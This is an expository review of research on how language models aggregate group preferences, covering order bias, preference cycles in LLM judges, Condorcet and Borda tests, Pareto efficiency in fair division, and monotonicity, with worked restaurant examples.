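### Model voters in Zurich

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of order and labels on model voters. The test built on an online experiment in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money. In that experiment, 180 university students voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 projects in Zurich, such as bike lanes and bird houses. GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B then each filled in 180 ballots for the same projects.

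The voters used four ballot formats: approving any number of projects, choosing exactly five, dividing ten points, and ranking five. For each format, Yang and colleagues added up the votes to rank all 24 projects, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, where 1 again means identical. The average agreement between formats was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and about 0.45 for LLaMA-2, so the choice of format affected the models' results more than the students'. When voters could approve any number of projects, the median student approved ten, LLaMA-2 seven and GPT-4 five. When dividing points, LLaMA-2 often gave out more than ten.

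Yang and colleagues then reversed the order of the projects and, in a separate test, reversed only their ID numbers. Reversing the order scrambled LLaMA-2's collective ranking (τ = −0.2). GPT-4's ranking was more stable in that test, but reversing the ID numbers raised some of its lowest-ranked projects. The study doesn't report how much the rankings vary when the same prompt is repeated. However, changing the temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 left each model's collective ranking largely intact (τ above 0.8), so chance is unlikely to explain LLaMA-2's τ of −0.2.

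The changes don't appear to follow a simple preference for the top of the list. In the extended version of the paper, Yang and colleagues report no significant correlation between a project's ID number and its final rank in any version of the test. But with only 24 projects, a correlation must reach about 0.4 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so they could have missed a moderate preference based on position. For example, LLaMA-2's correlation was 0.33 when the list was reversed.

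The models' ballots also varied very little. At temperature 1, two GPT-4 ballots of five projects typically had three or four in common. At 1.5, the ballots were about as varied as the students', but more random. To create more realistic voters, Yang and colleagues wrote personas from the students' survey answers about their district, the kinds of project they liked and how much cost mattered to them. With personas, GPT-4's strong preference for transport projects weakened, and its collective ranking moved closer to the students', with τ rising from 0.39 to 0.54. But its voters favoured their own district and the kind of project they liked most more strongly than the students did.

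Order effects are more serious when ballots are uniform. If 180 people react to a list in different ways, their biases partly cancel out, but 180 copies of one model share the same bias. A fixed rule that counts these ballots passes that bias on to the result, even in larger elections.

### Robust, fragile and indifferent preferences

A model that always picks the first of two options picks each of them half the time when a tester tries both orders. It may be indifferent between them, or it may have a preference that the order conceals. *Fragile Preferences* separates these cases by asking the same question at temperature 0 and at temperature 1, where the model's answers vary more:

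| Preference | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1, both orders combined |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | Same option in both orders | That option wins more than half the time |
| Fragile | Same position in both orders | One option wins more than half the time |
| Indifferent | Same position in both orders | Each option wins half the time |

The paper explains a fragile preference with a numerical example, retold here with restaurants. A model values Thai at 5 and pizza at 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. At temperature 0, whichever is listed first wins, since 5.2 beats 5.1 and 5.3 beats 5. At temperature 1, the first option's value also changes by a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4. Thai then wins 62.5% of the time when listed first, and pizza wins 87.5% of the time when listed first. Over both orders, pizza wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference for pizza. The method assumes being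 listed first helps both options equally.

The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on wall colours for a child's room and on resumes for four professions. The colours and the resumes each had four levels of quality. For each model and level, the researchers picked a pair of colours between which the model had no consistent preference. At temperature 0, the models chose by position at least 98% of the time. At temperature 1, with 600 comparisons per pair, the models significantly preferred one colour in eight of the twelve pairs. The reported p-values match one-sided tests, and with two-sided tests only seven pairs would show a significant preference. For resumes, the researchers found a significant preference in five of twelve pairs.

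Llama 3 8B, for example, chose hot pink over burgundy for a child's room 65% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0, it nearly always chose whichever color came second, so it recommended burgundy when hot pink came first. The paper calls burgundy strictly worse because the model chose it less often on average; nobody established that hot pink suits the room better. The researchers deliberately chose close pairs, so the results show that order can reverse a preference but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

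The direction of the bias depended on how good the options were. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini chose the first colour 98% of the time for the best pair, 89% for the next, 31% for the third and 21% for the worst. Reporting only the average, 60%, would greatly understate the effect. The middle of three options can benefit too. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle colour when the options came from the third-best level. A neutrality test should therefore include both attractive and unattractive options and report results for each position separately.

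The study also compared the effects of order and gender, using pairs of resumes with one man's name and one woman's. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 54.8% of the time, but it chose the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time. Since every pair appeared in both orders, these figures imply that a woman in the favoured position won about 98% of the time and a man in that position about 88%. Order also outweighed gender for Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. A gender bias may still do more harm than a larger order bias, because it always works against the same group, while an order bias harms different people if someone shuffles the list.

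Individual names also affected the result. Claude 3 Haiku preferred "Christopher Taylor" to "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, although the researchers chose names that would not signal different races or genders.

### Breaking ties and overriding votes

Choosing the first of two equally good options doesn't leave the group worse off, but it gives an advantage to whoever writes the list. If the order leads the model to choose an option the group likes less, the group is worse off, and shuffling the list only changes which option benefits.

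A tester can tell these faults apart by gradually increasing one option's lead. In this invented example, eight friends vote on Thai or pizza, and each cell gives Thai's chance of winning when it comes first, followed by its chance when it comes second:

| Votes for Thai and pizza | Model that breaks ties by order | Model that overrides votes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| 5 and 3 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 0% |
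| 6 and 2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 0% |
| 7 and 1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

A test with only the evenly split group could not distinguish the two models. The other profiles show that, for the second model, the order of the options can overturn a lead of up to four votes.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) makes a similar measurement in money, using models that shop for products. When prices were equal, every model nearly always chose the first product, but the discount needed to change that choice varied widely. For the price-sensitive models, being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price, so a slightly larger discount on the other product would outweigh it. It was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B, so those last two would pass up a very large saving because of the order.

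Another check is to offer the model the same restaurant twice, under two labels. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out that a model that is indifferent between two options and has no bias towards the first should give each label half the probability. Any departure from half must then come from the labels or their order. This test detects a bias but can't show whether the bias is strong enough to override a vote.

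### What newer models do

Newer models are much less sensitive to order when a question has a right answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the correct answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in each of four positions. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions reached 56.9 percentage points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. DeepSeek-V3.2 had almost no gap when it reasoned at length before answering. For GPT-5.2 the gap was between 2.2 and 8.1 points, depending on the prompt, but it was 20.8 points in Chinese, so an English test may not be enough for a multilingual group. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on checking answers to questions about videos. It also found that position bias was smaller in the strongest models but still present.

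The results are less reassuring for choices without a right answer. *Fragile Preferences* repeated the colour test with Claude Sonnet 4, which chose the first colour 91% of the time for the best pair and the second colour 98% of the time for the worst pair. In *PerSo* (2026), models chose between two persuaders. Twelve of the 15 picked the first between 45% and 58% of the time, while the other three favoured the second. Those averages could hide opposite biases, as GPT-4o-mini's 60% does.

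The difference may come from the task, since the order of options is less likely to affect a model's answer when there is a known right one. A group decision has a right answer if the group has named a voting rule, but a request for "the fairest choice" leaves more room for order to matter. None of these studies permutes the options on a group's complete ballots, so we don't know how often current models violate neutrality when they combine people's preferences.

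### When a name carries information

Replacing "Option B" with the name of a real restaurant changes the request, as Du's restaurant and travel wordings did. The model may have information that the restaurant is expensive, has no vegetarian dishes or closed last year, which can be a good reason to change its answer. A changed answer therefore does not necessarily violate neutrality.

To test the effect of a name alone, the tester can invent two restaurants, give them the same description and swap their names. With real restaurants, the tester can state the relevant facts in every version of the prompt and compare the real names with neutral labels. If the answer still changes, the model may be using facts the tester left out, or it may be biased towards a famous name, and this test can't distinguish the two.

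A rule can use context and still be neutral. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) proposes rules that can use people's preferences over some options outside the menu but don't depend on the options' labels. A neutral model would likewise respond to a fact about a restaurant in the same way whichever restaurant it concerns. If the friends vote for a restaurant that has closed, the model can tell them and let them vote again. Silently choosing another restaurant would replace their judgment with the model's.

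### People react to order too

The order of options can affect people's choices too, so human voters are not a perfectly neutral standard. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (Fioravanti and Terzopoulou, 2026) cites a large literature on ballot order in elections, and a study of interviews in which evaluators rated candidates lower after seeing strong ones. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people choosing from randomly ordered lists showed a stronger position bias than most of the models did. Yang and colleagues could not make this comparison for Zurich because the students' experiment did not test the effect of order.

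Fioravanti and Terzopoulou model a voter who sees the options one at a time and approves an option only if it is acceptable and better than everything she has seen so far. She can't withdraw an approval later. Suppose five friends are choosing between a Thai restaurant and a pizza restaurant. All five find both acceptable, but two prefer Thai and three prefer pizza. If each sees their favourite first, they approve only that one, and pizza wins by 3 to 2. If everyone sees Thai first, the two who prefer Thai approve only Thai, while the other three approve both. Thai then wins by 5 to 3, although nobody's preferences have changed.

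Approval voting is neutral, so the order bias comes from how voters form their ballots. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou call a rule anchor-proof if the order in which voters see the options never changes the result. They prove that the only anchor-proof rules for approval ballots are those that ignore the ballots and always return the same result. Showing the options in random order can reduce the bias on average, but the order may still change the result of a particular election.

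Ranked ballots can avoid this problem. In *Anchor-proofness in Voting with Ranked Ballots* (2026), Fioravanti and Terzopoulou let the same voters rank the options they keep. A rule is then anchor-proof if and only if it uses only each voter's first choice, as plurality does. Each voter always keeps her favourite option and ranks it first, but the order in which the options are presented can change the rest of her ranking.

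Not every model voter has this protection. Llama 3 8B switched its choice between hot pink and burgundy when the two options swapped places, so order can change even a model's first choice. A plurality vote would then count the wrong favourite.

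## Testing whether a model's choices fit together across comparisons and groups

Judging a long list of proposals in one prompt is difficult, so people may ask a model to compare two at a time and work out the group's choice from its answers. These answers can contradict one another even if each is reasonable on its own.

### Cycles in the ballots and cycles in the model

In the friends' cyclic profile from earlier, a model that reports each majority correctly will answer that the group prefers Thai to pizza, pizza to sushi and sushi to Thai. This cycle comes from the ballots, so it isn't evidence of an error in the aggregator.

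In the friends' original profile, Thai beats pizza two to one, and all three friends rank sushi last. If the model gives the same three answers here, the first two match the majority, but all three friends disagree with the third, so the cycle comes from the model and not from the friends' preferences.

In both cases, the order of comparisons decides the winner. Suppose the tester compares two restaurants and then compares the winner with the third:

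| First comparison | Winner | Second comparison | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai and pizza | Thai | Thai and sushi | sushi |
| Pizza and sushi | pizza | pizza and Thai | Thai |
| Sushi and Thai | sushi | sushi and pizza | pizza |

The restaurant that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the result. With the original ballots, that person could send the group to the sushi bar.

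A tester can distinguish the two kinds of cycle by using ordinary software to count the majority for every pair. If the majorities form no cycle, the model introduced any cycle in its answers. If the majorities form a cycle but the model's answers form a ranking, that ranking contradicts at least one majority. Any rule that outputs a ranking must do the same, so this isn't necessarily a mistake.

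Majority cycles are rare in small random profiles. When three people rank three options, 12 of the 216 possible profiles (5.6%) are cyclic. Cycles become more common with more options, but *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) cautions that uniformly random rankings are often unrealistic. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that a model should reflect cycles by choosing with probabilities instead of always naming one winner. Testers should therefore report results for cyclic profiles separately.

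### Models that judge answers

Most of the evidence on cycles created by models is indirect and comes from models that judge texts. Developers often rank chatbots by having a strong model compare each chatbot's answers with those of a single baseline chatbot. This ranking is reliable only if the judge's preferences are transitive.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this assumption with 20 chatbots' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a common benchmark. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo at temperature 0. They saw each pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. The table gives the share of instructions on which a judge's preferences among three chatbots' answers were not transitive:

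| The three chatbots | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Best two close, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Each close to the next | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that chose at random between each pair of three chatbots would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cyclic. GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, but its rate of cycles doubled when the chatbots were close in quality. Group decisions are often close too, so a test that uses only lopsided profiles could miss most of the cycles.

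Position bias causes some of these cycles, but GPT-4-Turbo also produced them on instructions where swapping the order of the answers changed none of its preferences. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but led to more cycles. Letting it declare ties also led to more cycles. Both judges are old models, so these rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

When Xu and colleagues averaged the verdicts over all the instructions, no cycles remained among the 20 chatbots. The ranking still depended on the choice of baseline. They ranked the chatbots 20 times, using each as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the chatbots kept the same position throughout.

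### Comparing every pair

Xu and colleagues' remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every chatbot meets every other. They then fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot i a score βᵢ and predicts that i beats j with probability

1/(1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

The fitted scores are those that make the observed results most likely. The researchers compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. With a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, agreement between the rankings (Kendall's τ) rose from 0.82 with a fixed baseline to 0.86 with the tournament. A full tournament requires many matches, so they also tested a version that matches each newcomer with chatbots of similar strength. This version takes about 5 matches instead of 19 to add a chatbot to a list of 20, and its rankings were almost as good.

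For a group decision, comparing every pair stops the order of comparisons from deciding the winner, but it doesn't correct the model's mistakes. If the model's answers about the friends' original ballots form a cycle, each of the three restaurants wins one comparison, so the sushi bar gets the same score as the other two even though every friend prefers Thai to sushi.

Fitting scores also amounts to choosing a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their Borda scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that such a ranking need not put the Condorcet winner first. For the earlier group of nine people, if we enter the vote shares for each pair, Thai, the Borda winner, comes first. If we enter only the winner of each pair, pizza, the Condorcet winner, comes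 first because it wins both of its comparisons.

### Filtering cyclic training data

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to train a more consistent judge. They had a strong model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare answers from 14 chatbots, then looked for groups of answers connected by cycles. Within each group, they ranked the answers by number of wins and discarded the comparisons that contradicted this ranking. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the remaining data, about 80% of the original.

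Averaged over five sets of questions, 64.3% of answers were part of cycles after training on all the data, compared with 50.5% after training on the filtered data. Discarding a random 20% of the data did not help, so the improvement depended on which comparisons were removed. But agreement with human judges rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, so a model can become much more consistent without becoming much better at judging what people prefer.

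These percentages measure something different from GPT-4-Turbo's, so the fact that they look far worse can be misleading. Yu and colleagues count every answer that belongs to a group connected by a cycle. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers perfectly, except that it prefers the worst to the best. That one verdict puts all seven answers in one cycle, so the measure is 100%.

Counting triples gives a milder result. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classical formula for the number of cyclic triples among n options, where option i wins sᵢ comparisons:

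T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

The first term is the total number of triples. The sum is the number of triples without a cycle, since in each of these exactly one option beats both others. In the example, the seven answers have 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, so T = 35 − 30 = 5, or 14% of the triples.

*Aligning with Logic* (2024) takes a related approach, estimating rankings from noisy comparisons and using them to refine and extend the training data. Both methods treat cycles as errors. But if the comparisons come from several people, a cycle may reflect real disagreement among them, which filtering would hide.

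### Choosing from larger menus

People also expect a model's choice from a long menu to fit its choice from a short one. The economist Amartya Sen stated two conditions for such consistency. Condition α, or contraction consistency, requires that an option chosen from a menu still be chosen when other options are removed. If a model picks pizza from Thai, pizza and sushi, it must also pick pizza from Thai and pizza. Condition β, or expansion consistency, applies to ties. If a model chooses both Thai and pizza from a short menu, it must choose both or neither when options are added.

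In a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay tested four small open models on film recommendations built from MovieLens data. The last column below, calculated for this report as a comparison, shows how often a model that picks one film at random would fail the simplest version of each test, with menus of two and three films.

| Condition | Violations | Random choice |
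|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 5–13% | 25% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 30–59% | 33% |
| Sen's α | 37–65% | 50% |
| Sen's β | 4–6% | 0% |

Upadhyay concludes that the models are fairly consistent when comparing pairs and much less so when choosing from sets. The difference may be real, but random choice would produce some of it. A model choosing at random from three films would violate α half the time when one of the rejected films is removed, because it is equally likely to pick either remaining film. The rate rises with larger menus, reaching 80% when five films remain. A model that never names more than one film cannot violate β as defined here, so a low violation rate may only mean that the condition seldom applies.

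The study's abstract mentions no repeat baseline, so its rates do not separate sampling noise from stable inconsistency. The study is also indirect evidence about combining ballots, because it tests a recommender's own choices between films.

### Noise, or several rankings at once

Cycles within a run and changes between runs are faults that can occur separately. Pokharel and colleagues measured both when three small open models compared homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, but its rankings were the least stable on two. Qwen had the most stable rankings on all four but the most cycles on three.

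They also argue that the cycles don't behave like noise around a single ranking, because the share of cyclic triples in the real data stayed flat as cases were added. In their noise model, where cases are evenly spaced in urgency, that share shrinks towards zero. But the flat rate is not evidence against noise, because they formed the smaller sets by drawing cases at random from the full set. A random subset has on average the same share of cyclic triples as the full set, whatever causes the cycles.

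Repeated choices allow a better test. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 with choice experiments designed for people. They used Bayesian model selection, which weighs how well competing statistical models explain the data, so that an occasional inconsistent choice doesn't count as a violation of transitivity.

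Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked what could produce the cycles. Seven open models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, judging which joke was funnier, whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings, with repeated runs.

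The researchers first tested whether one noisy ranking could explain the choices. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, then under a single ranking with independent noise it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. Almost every combination of model and task fell short by more than noise could explain. The violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed, so changes in wording and order can't fully explain them.

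Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may behave as if it held several rankings, each coherent. Suppose that for each question a model draws one of the three rankings in the friends' cyclic profile, with equal probability. It will then prefer Thai to pizza, pizza to sushi and sushi to Thai, each two-thirds of the time, so a single model's choices reproduce Condorcet's majority cycle.

In their statistical model, the probability of choosing i over j is

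pᵢⱼ = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ)/(1 + e^(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))].

Here πₖ is the probability of drawing ranking k, θᵢₖ is item i's score in that ranking, and αₖ is the probability that the model picks at random instead of using the scores. With one ranking and no random picks, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

A model with more rankings always fits the data at least as well as one with fewer, so Chawla and colleagues tested theirs on pairs left out of the fitting. They divided the pairs into five groups, fitted the model to four, predicted the choices in the fifth, and repeated this for each group. In most cases, the mixture of up to five rankings predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for half-lives and for the self-driving car.

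This is good evidence against treating all cycles as independent noise, but it doesn't establish that a model contains separate rankings. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across items, and that they have no independent confirmation of the rankings they infer. Their estimates of the number of rankings are also uncertain. The method reliably recovered up to four rankings from simulated data but did worse with five, and some estimates, such as 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B in the car dilemmas, are close to five.

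An inferred ranking doesn't necessarily represent a set of values. Two of the rankings inferred for DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities, while its main ranking placed Denver 41st, which looks like confusion about a fact. Some models needed only one ranking, such as Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, where the human data needed between two and three.

If this account is right, averaging a model's answers over many runs won't remove a cycle, because the averaged answers also contain it. Asking for a complete ranking in one response would prevent cycles within that response, but the next run might return a different ranking.

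### Does the model choose the Condorcet winner?

To test this directly, a tester gives the model complete ballots that have a Condorcet winner and records how often it chooses that option. The profiles must separate Condorcet's standard from other rules. In the friends' original profile, Thai wins under all the common rules for ranked ballots, so choosing it reveals little. Two other profiles are more useful:

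| Ballots | Condorcet winner | Borda winner | Plurality winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine people from earlier | pizza | Thai | Thai |
| 2 Thai, pizza, sushi; 2 sushi, pizza, Thai; 1 pizza, Thai, sushi | pizza | pizza | Thai and sushi tie |

A model that chooses pizza in both cases behaves as Condorcet's standard requires. Choosing Thai in the first case and pizza in the second would fit the Borda count. The tester needs many such profiles, with the restaurants' names shuffled, because a model that always chooses pizza would also pass.

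Searches found no experiment of this kind. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) had models make their own choices between pairs of patients, but did not ask them to combine voters' ballots. It reports that, for each of nine models, the same patient profile beat all the others, making it a Condorcet winner. This rules out a cycle at the top of those models' preferences.

A model's choice can be reasonable even if it isn't the Condorcet winner. In an experiment by the economist Sandro Ambuehl on how people think a group's rankings should be combined, few participants followed the majority principle, and most gave more weight to compromise options. A model that also favors compromise may match what many users want, but it should then favor compromise for every group.

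### Splitting a group and putting it back together

To test consistency across groups, the tester splits a profile into halves, asks the model to choose for each half, and then asks it to choose for everyone. Cases where the model chooses differently for the two halves don't count, so the report should state how many cases remained.

Sampling noise produces violations here too. Suppose a model chooses Thai 90% of the time and pizza 10% of the time for each half of the group and for the whole group. The halves will agree in 82% of trials, and the whole group will get a different answer in 11% of those. To reduce this noise, the tester can run each prompt many times and compare the most frequent winners.

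A model that follows Condorcet's standard can also violate consistency, as in the earlier case of the friends and their six colleagues. The tester can rule out this explanation by using halves that have the same Condorcet winner. If a majority in each half prefers Thai to pizza, so does a majority of the whole group. The same holds for every other option, so Thai remains the Condorcet winner. Points-based rules are consistent on every profile. A model that chooses Thai for both halves but something else for the whole group is therefore following neither standard.

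The combined prompt is also longer, and the models Waterschoot and colleagues tested made more mistakes as the number of ratings grew. To check whether length is the cause, the tester can list every ballot a second time under a new name. This leaves every majority and the ranking by points unchanged, so a different winner suggests that the model has trouble with the longer list.

Searches found no results for this test either, so how often current models violate consistency is unknown. Bachmann and colleagues say future work should assess how relevant consistency and other axioms are to AI systems.

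## Testing whether a model respects unanimity and added support

People deliberately violate Pareto efficiency when they divide things up, and instant-runoff voting violates monotonicity, even though both axioms may seem too reasonable to break. A tester therefore has to find out why a model violates an axiom, as well as how often.

### Planting a worse option

To test Pareto efficiency, the tester adds an option that everyone likes less than another one on the menu, and counts how often the model chooses it. In the friends' original profile, sushi is already such an option, but all three friends rank it last, so it is easy to avoid. A noodle bar placed directly below Thai on every ballot is a harder test:

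| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Thai | noodles | pizza | sushi |
| Ben | Thai | noodles | pizza | sushi |
| Carla | pizza | Thai | noodles | sushi |

With four options, the Borda count gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, so Thai gets 8, noodles and pizza get 5 each, and sushi gets none. Choosing pizza would be questionable but efficient, because Carla likes it best. Choosing noodles would violate the axiom, because all three friends prefer Thai to noodles. This test needs no repeat baseline, because every choice of noodles is a violation. If a model never chooses the planted option in 300 such profiles, its true violation rate on them is probably below 1%.

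Ratings make it possible to test separately for Pareto efficiency and unanimity, which Bachmann and colleagues distinguish. Unanimity excludes an option only if everyone strictly prefers the same alternative. Suppose the friends rate Thai 4, 9 and 9, and the planted option 4, 5 and 5, as in the earlier example of a tie under the least-misery rule. Choosing the planted option violates Pareto efficiency but not unanimity. If the planted option gets 3, 5 and 5 instead, everyone prefers Thai, and the additive, least-misery and most-pleasure rules all choose Thai. A model that chooses the planted option only in the first case may be using only the least satisfied person's ratings, while a model that chooses it in both cases is following none of these rules.

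*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) defines a weaker form of Pareto efficiency for rules that give each option a probability of winning. If everyone ranks Thai above noodles, Thai must be at least as likely to win as noodles. A model that chooses Thai 60% of the time and noodles 10% of the time satisfies this version. A model that ignores the ballots and gives every option the same chance also satisfies it, so testers should still count how often the planted option wins.

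Du did not plant options, but at least 99.4% of his models' delegated choices on the conflict profiles were efficient. Random choice would violate the axiom roughly half the time on those profiles, which had only two people and five options. Claude made 15 of the 21 choices that may have violated it, all of them with invented ratings.

### Dividing goods among several people

Models did much worse in a study where they had to construct the outcome. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe had given to people in 2007. Each problem gives the value of several goods to each of a few people, and three also include money to divide. The researchers asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem and allowed it to leave goods unassigned.

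The table shows how often the answers met three standards. A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. The last column counts divisions with the smallest possible gap between the best-off and worst-off person.

| | Pareto efficient | Envy-free | Most equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.7% | 40.9% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.1% | 51.1% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.0% | 25.8% | 6.5% |
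| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39.7% | 38.6% | 7.9% |
| People | 45.8% | 43.8% | 30.7% |

People violated Pareto efficiency in more than half their answers, more often than any model except Gemini. Many of these violations were deliberate. In the simplest problem, two people have different favourites among three goods, and the third good is worth only 5 to each of them. Seventy percent of the people asked gave each person their favourite and threw the third good away. Giving the third good to either person would have made that person better off without hurting the other, but the other would then have envied them. The models also discarded goods in such cases.

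Another problem shows how differently the models and people answered. It has three people and four goods:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Person 2 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

The next table gives people's most frequent answer, followed by the models' most frequent answers:

| Value to persons 1, 2 and 3 | Total | Pareto efficient | Who proposed it |
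|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 45, 45 | 135 | no | 33% of people, 1% of GPT-4o's answers |
| 48, 60, 52 | 160 | yes | 57% of Claude's answers, 43% of GPT-4o's |
| 48, 20, 97 | 165 | yes | 69% of Llama's answers |
| 48, 40, 52 | 140 | no | 29% of Gemini's answers |

A third of the people chose a perfectly equal division over one that would have given all three recipients more. Gemini's most frequent answer wasted good 2, which was worth 20 to person 2. Llama's most frequent answer gave each good to whoever valued it most, so person 3 got almost five times as much value as person 2.

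Llama's division is Pareto efficient despite this gap, because person 2 can gain only if someone else loses. Moving good 3 to person 2, for example, would lower person 3's total by 45 points. Giving all four goods to person 3 would also be efficient, because the others could gain only by taking goods from person 3. Pareto efficiency rules out only waste, so a very unequal division can satisfy it.

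The models answered differently when they chose from a menu. Hosseini and Khanna showed them the divisions that people had proposed most often and asked which was fairest. On this problem, GPT-4o and Claude chose 45, 45, 45 more than 80% of the time, although they almost never proposed it themselves. In effect, they failed a planted-option test. But if the people concerned dislike unequal shares, the listed values leave out part of their preferences, and equal shares may not be worse for everyone.

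The wording of the request also matters. When the researchers asked for "an allocation" or the "most desirable" one instead of the fairest, all four models tended to maximise the total, which is always efficient. A tester should therefore use a neutral request, or report the results for "fairest" separately.

Some of the inefficient answers were mistakes, in which the models compared numbers incorrectly or misapplied a definition of fairness. About 28% of Gemini's answers met none of the study's standards of fairness or efficiency, compared with 14% to 15% for the other models and for people. This share is a better measure of error than the Pareto column, because it leaves out violations that made the division fairer.

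These models date from 2024. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model played one of four pirates sharing a treasure, and in some versions it could keep its share or swap with another pirate. The models were far more willing than people to accept swaps that helped someone and hurt nobody. Unlike people, they almost never accepted a swap that left them worse off and another pirate better off. Because the models were deciding about their own shares, the study is only indirect evidence of how they combine other people's preferences.

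### Adding support to the winner

To test monotonicity, the tester raises the model's chosen option on one ballot and asks again. Suppose the model chooses Thai for Ana, Carla, Ben and Dev, whose ballots give Thai a Borda lead of 6 to 5 over pizza. The tester moves Thai above pizza on Ben's ballot, which widens the lead to 7 to 4. If the model now chooses pizza, it violates monotonicity, because Thai has lost after gaining support. If the model had chosen pizza at first, the tester would have raised pizza instead, for example above sushi on Carla's ballot. The test doesn't require a correct answer, because it starts from whatever the model chose.

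A single pair of runs is weak evidence, because the winner may change by chance. Running the original prompt ten times and taking the most frequent winner is better, but it introduces a bias. If the model chooses Thai and pizza equally often, whichever is ahead after ten runs will have won 6.2 of them on average. It will win only about five of ten new runs, so its win rate will seem to have fallen by 12 percentage points even if the added support had no effect. The tester should therefore use the first runs only to identify the winner, then run both versions of the prompt again.

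Suppose Thai wins 70 of 100 new runs of the original prompt, but only 50 of 100 runs after Ben ranks it higher. Its win rate falls by 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 33, which is good evidence that the model fails to respect added support on this profile.

An average over many profiles can hide such cases. Extra support usually helps, so the winner may lose less often overall than in the repeat baseline, even if the added support hurts it on a few profiles. Repeated runs on individual close contests are more informative. None of the studies discussed here includes this test on a group's ballots.

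### When a member answers back

In a group chat, people can also add support for an option after the model has chosen it. Suppose the model recommends Thai, and Ben writes that Thai is now his favourite. If his message makes the model more likely to switch to pizza, the model violates monotonicity.

If Carla objects that she now likes Thai least, support for Thai has fallen, and monotonicity allows the model to switch. If Dev objects only by repeating that he prefers pizza, nobody's preferences have changed, and a model that switches to pizza has in effect counted his ballot twice. The tester can have each friend in turn repeat their ballot as an objection and compare how often the model switches for each. A neutral message, such as a request to confirm the choice, serves as a baseline, because any second message may change the answer.

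The available evidence concerns single users. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that models often abandon an answer when a user challenges it in a follow-up message, even if the question has a definite answer, and that they behave differently when they evaluate the competing answers without this back-and-forth. A group's result might also depend on whether Dev argues for pizza before or after the model recommends Thai, but this is conjecture.

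Searches found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that measures how often a model changes a group's choice when one member objects. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether assistants serving several people with conflicting requests follow explicit rules about whose requests take priority, but it leaves general preference aggregation to future work.

### A facilitator that shifts the outcome

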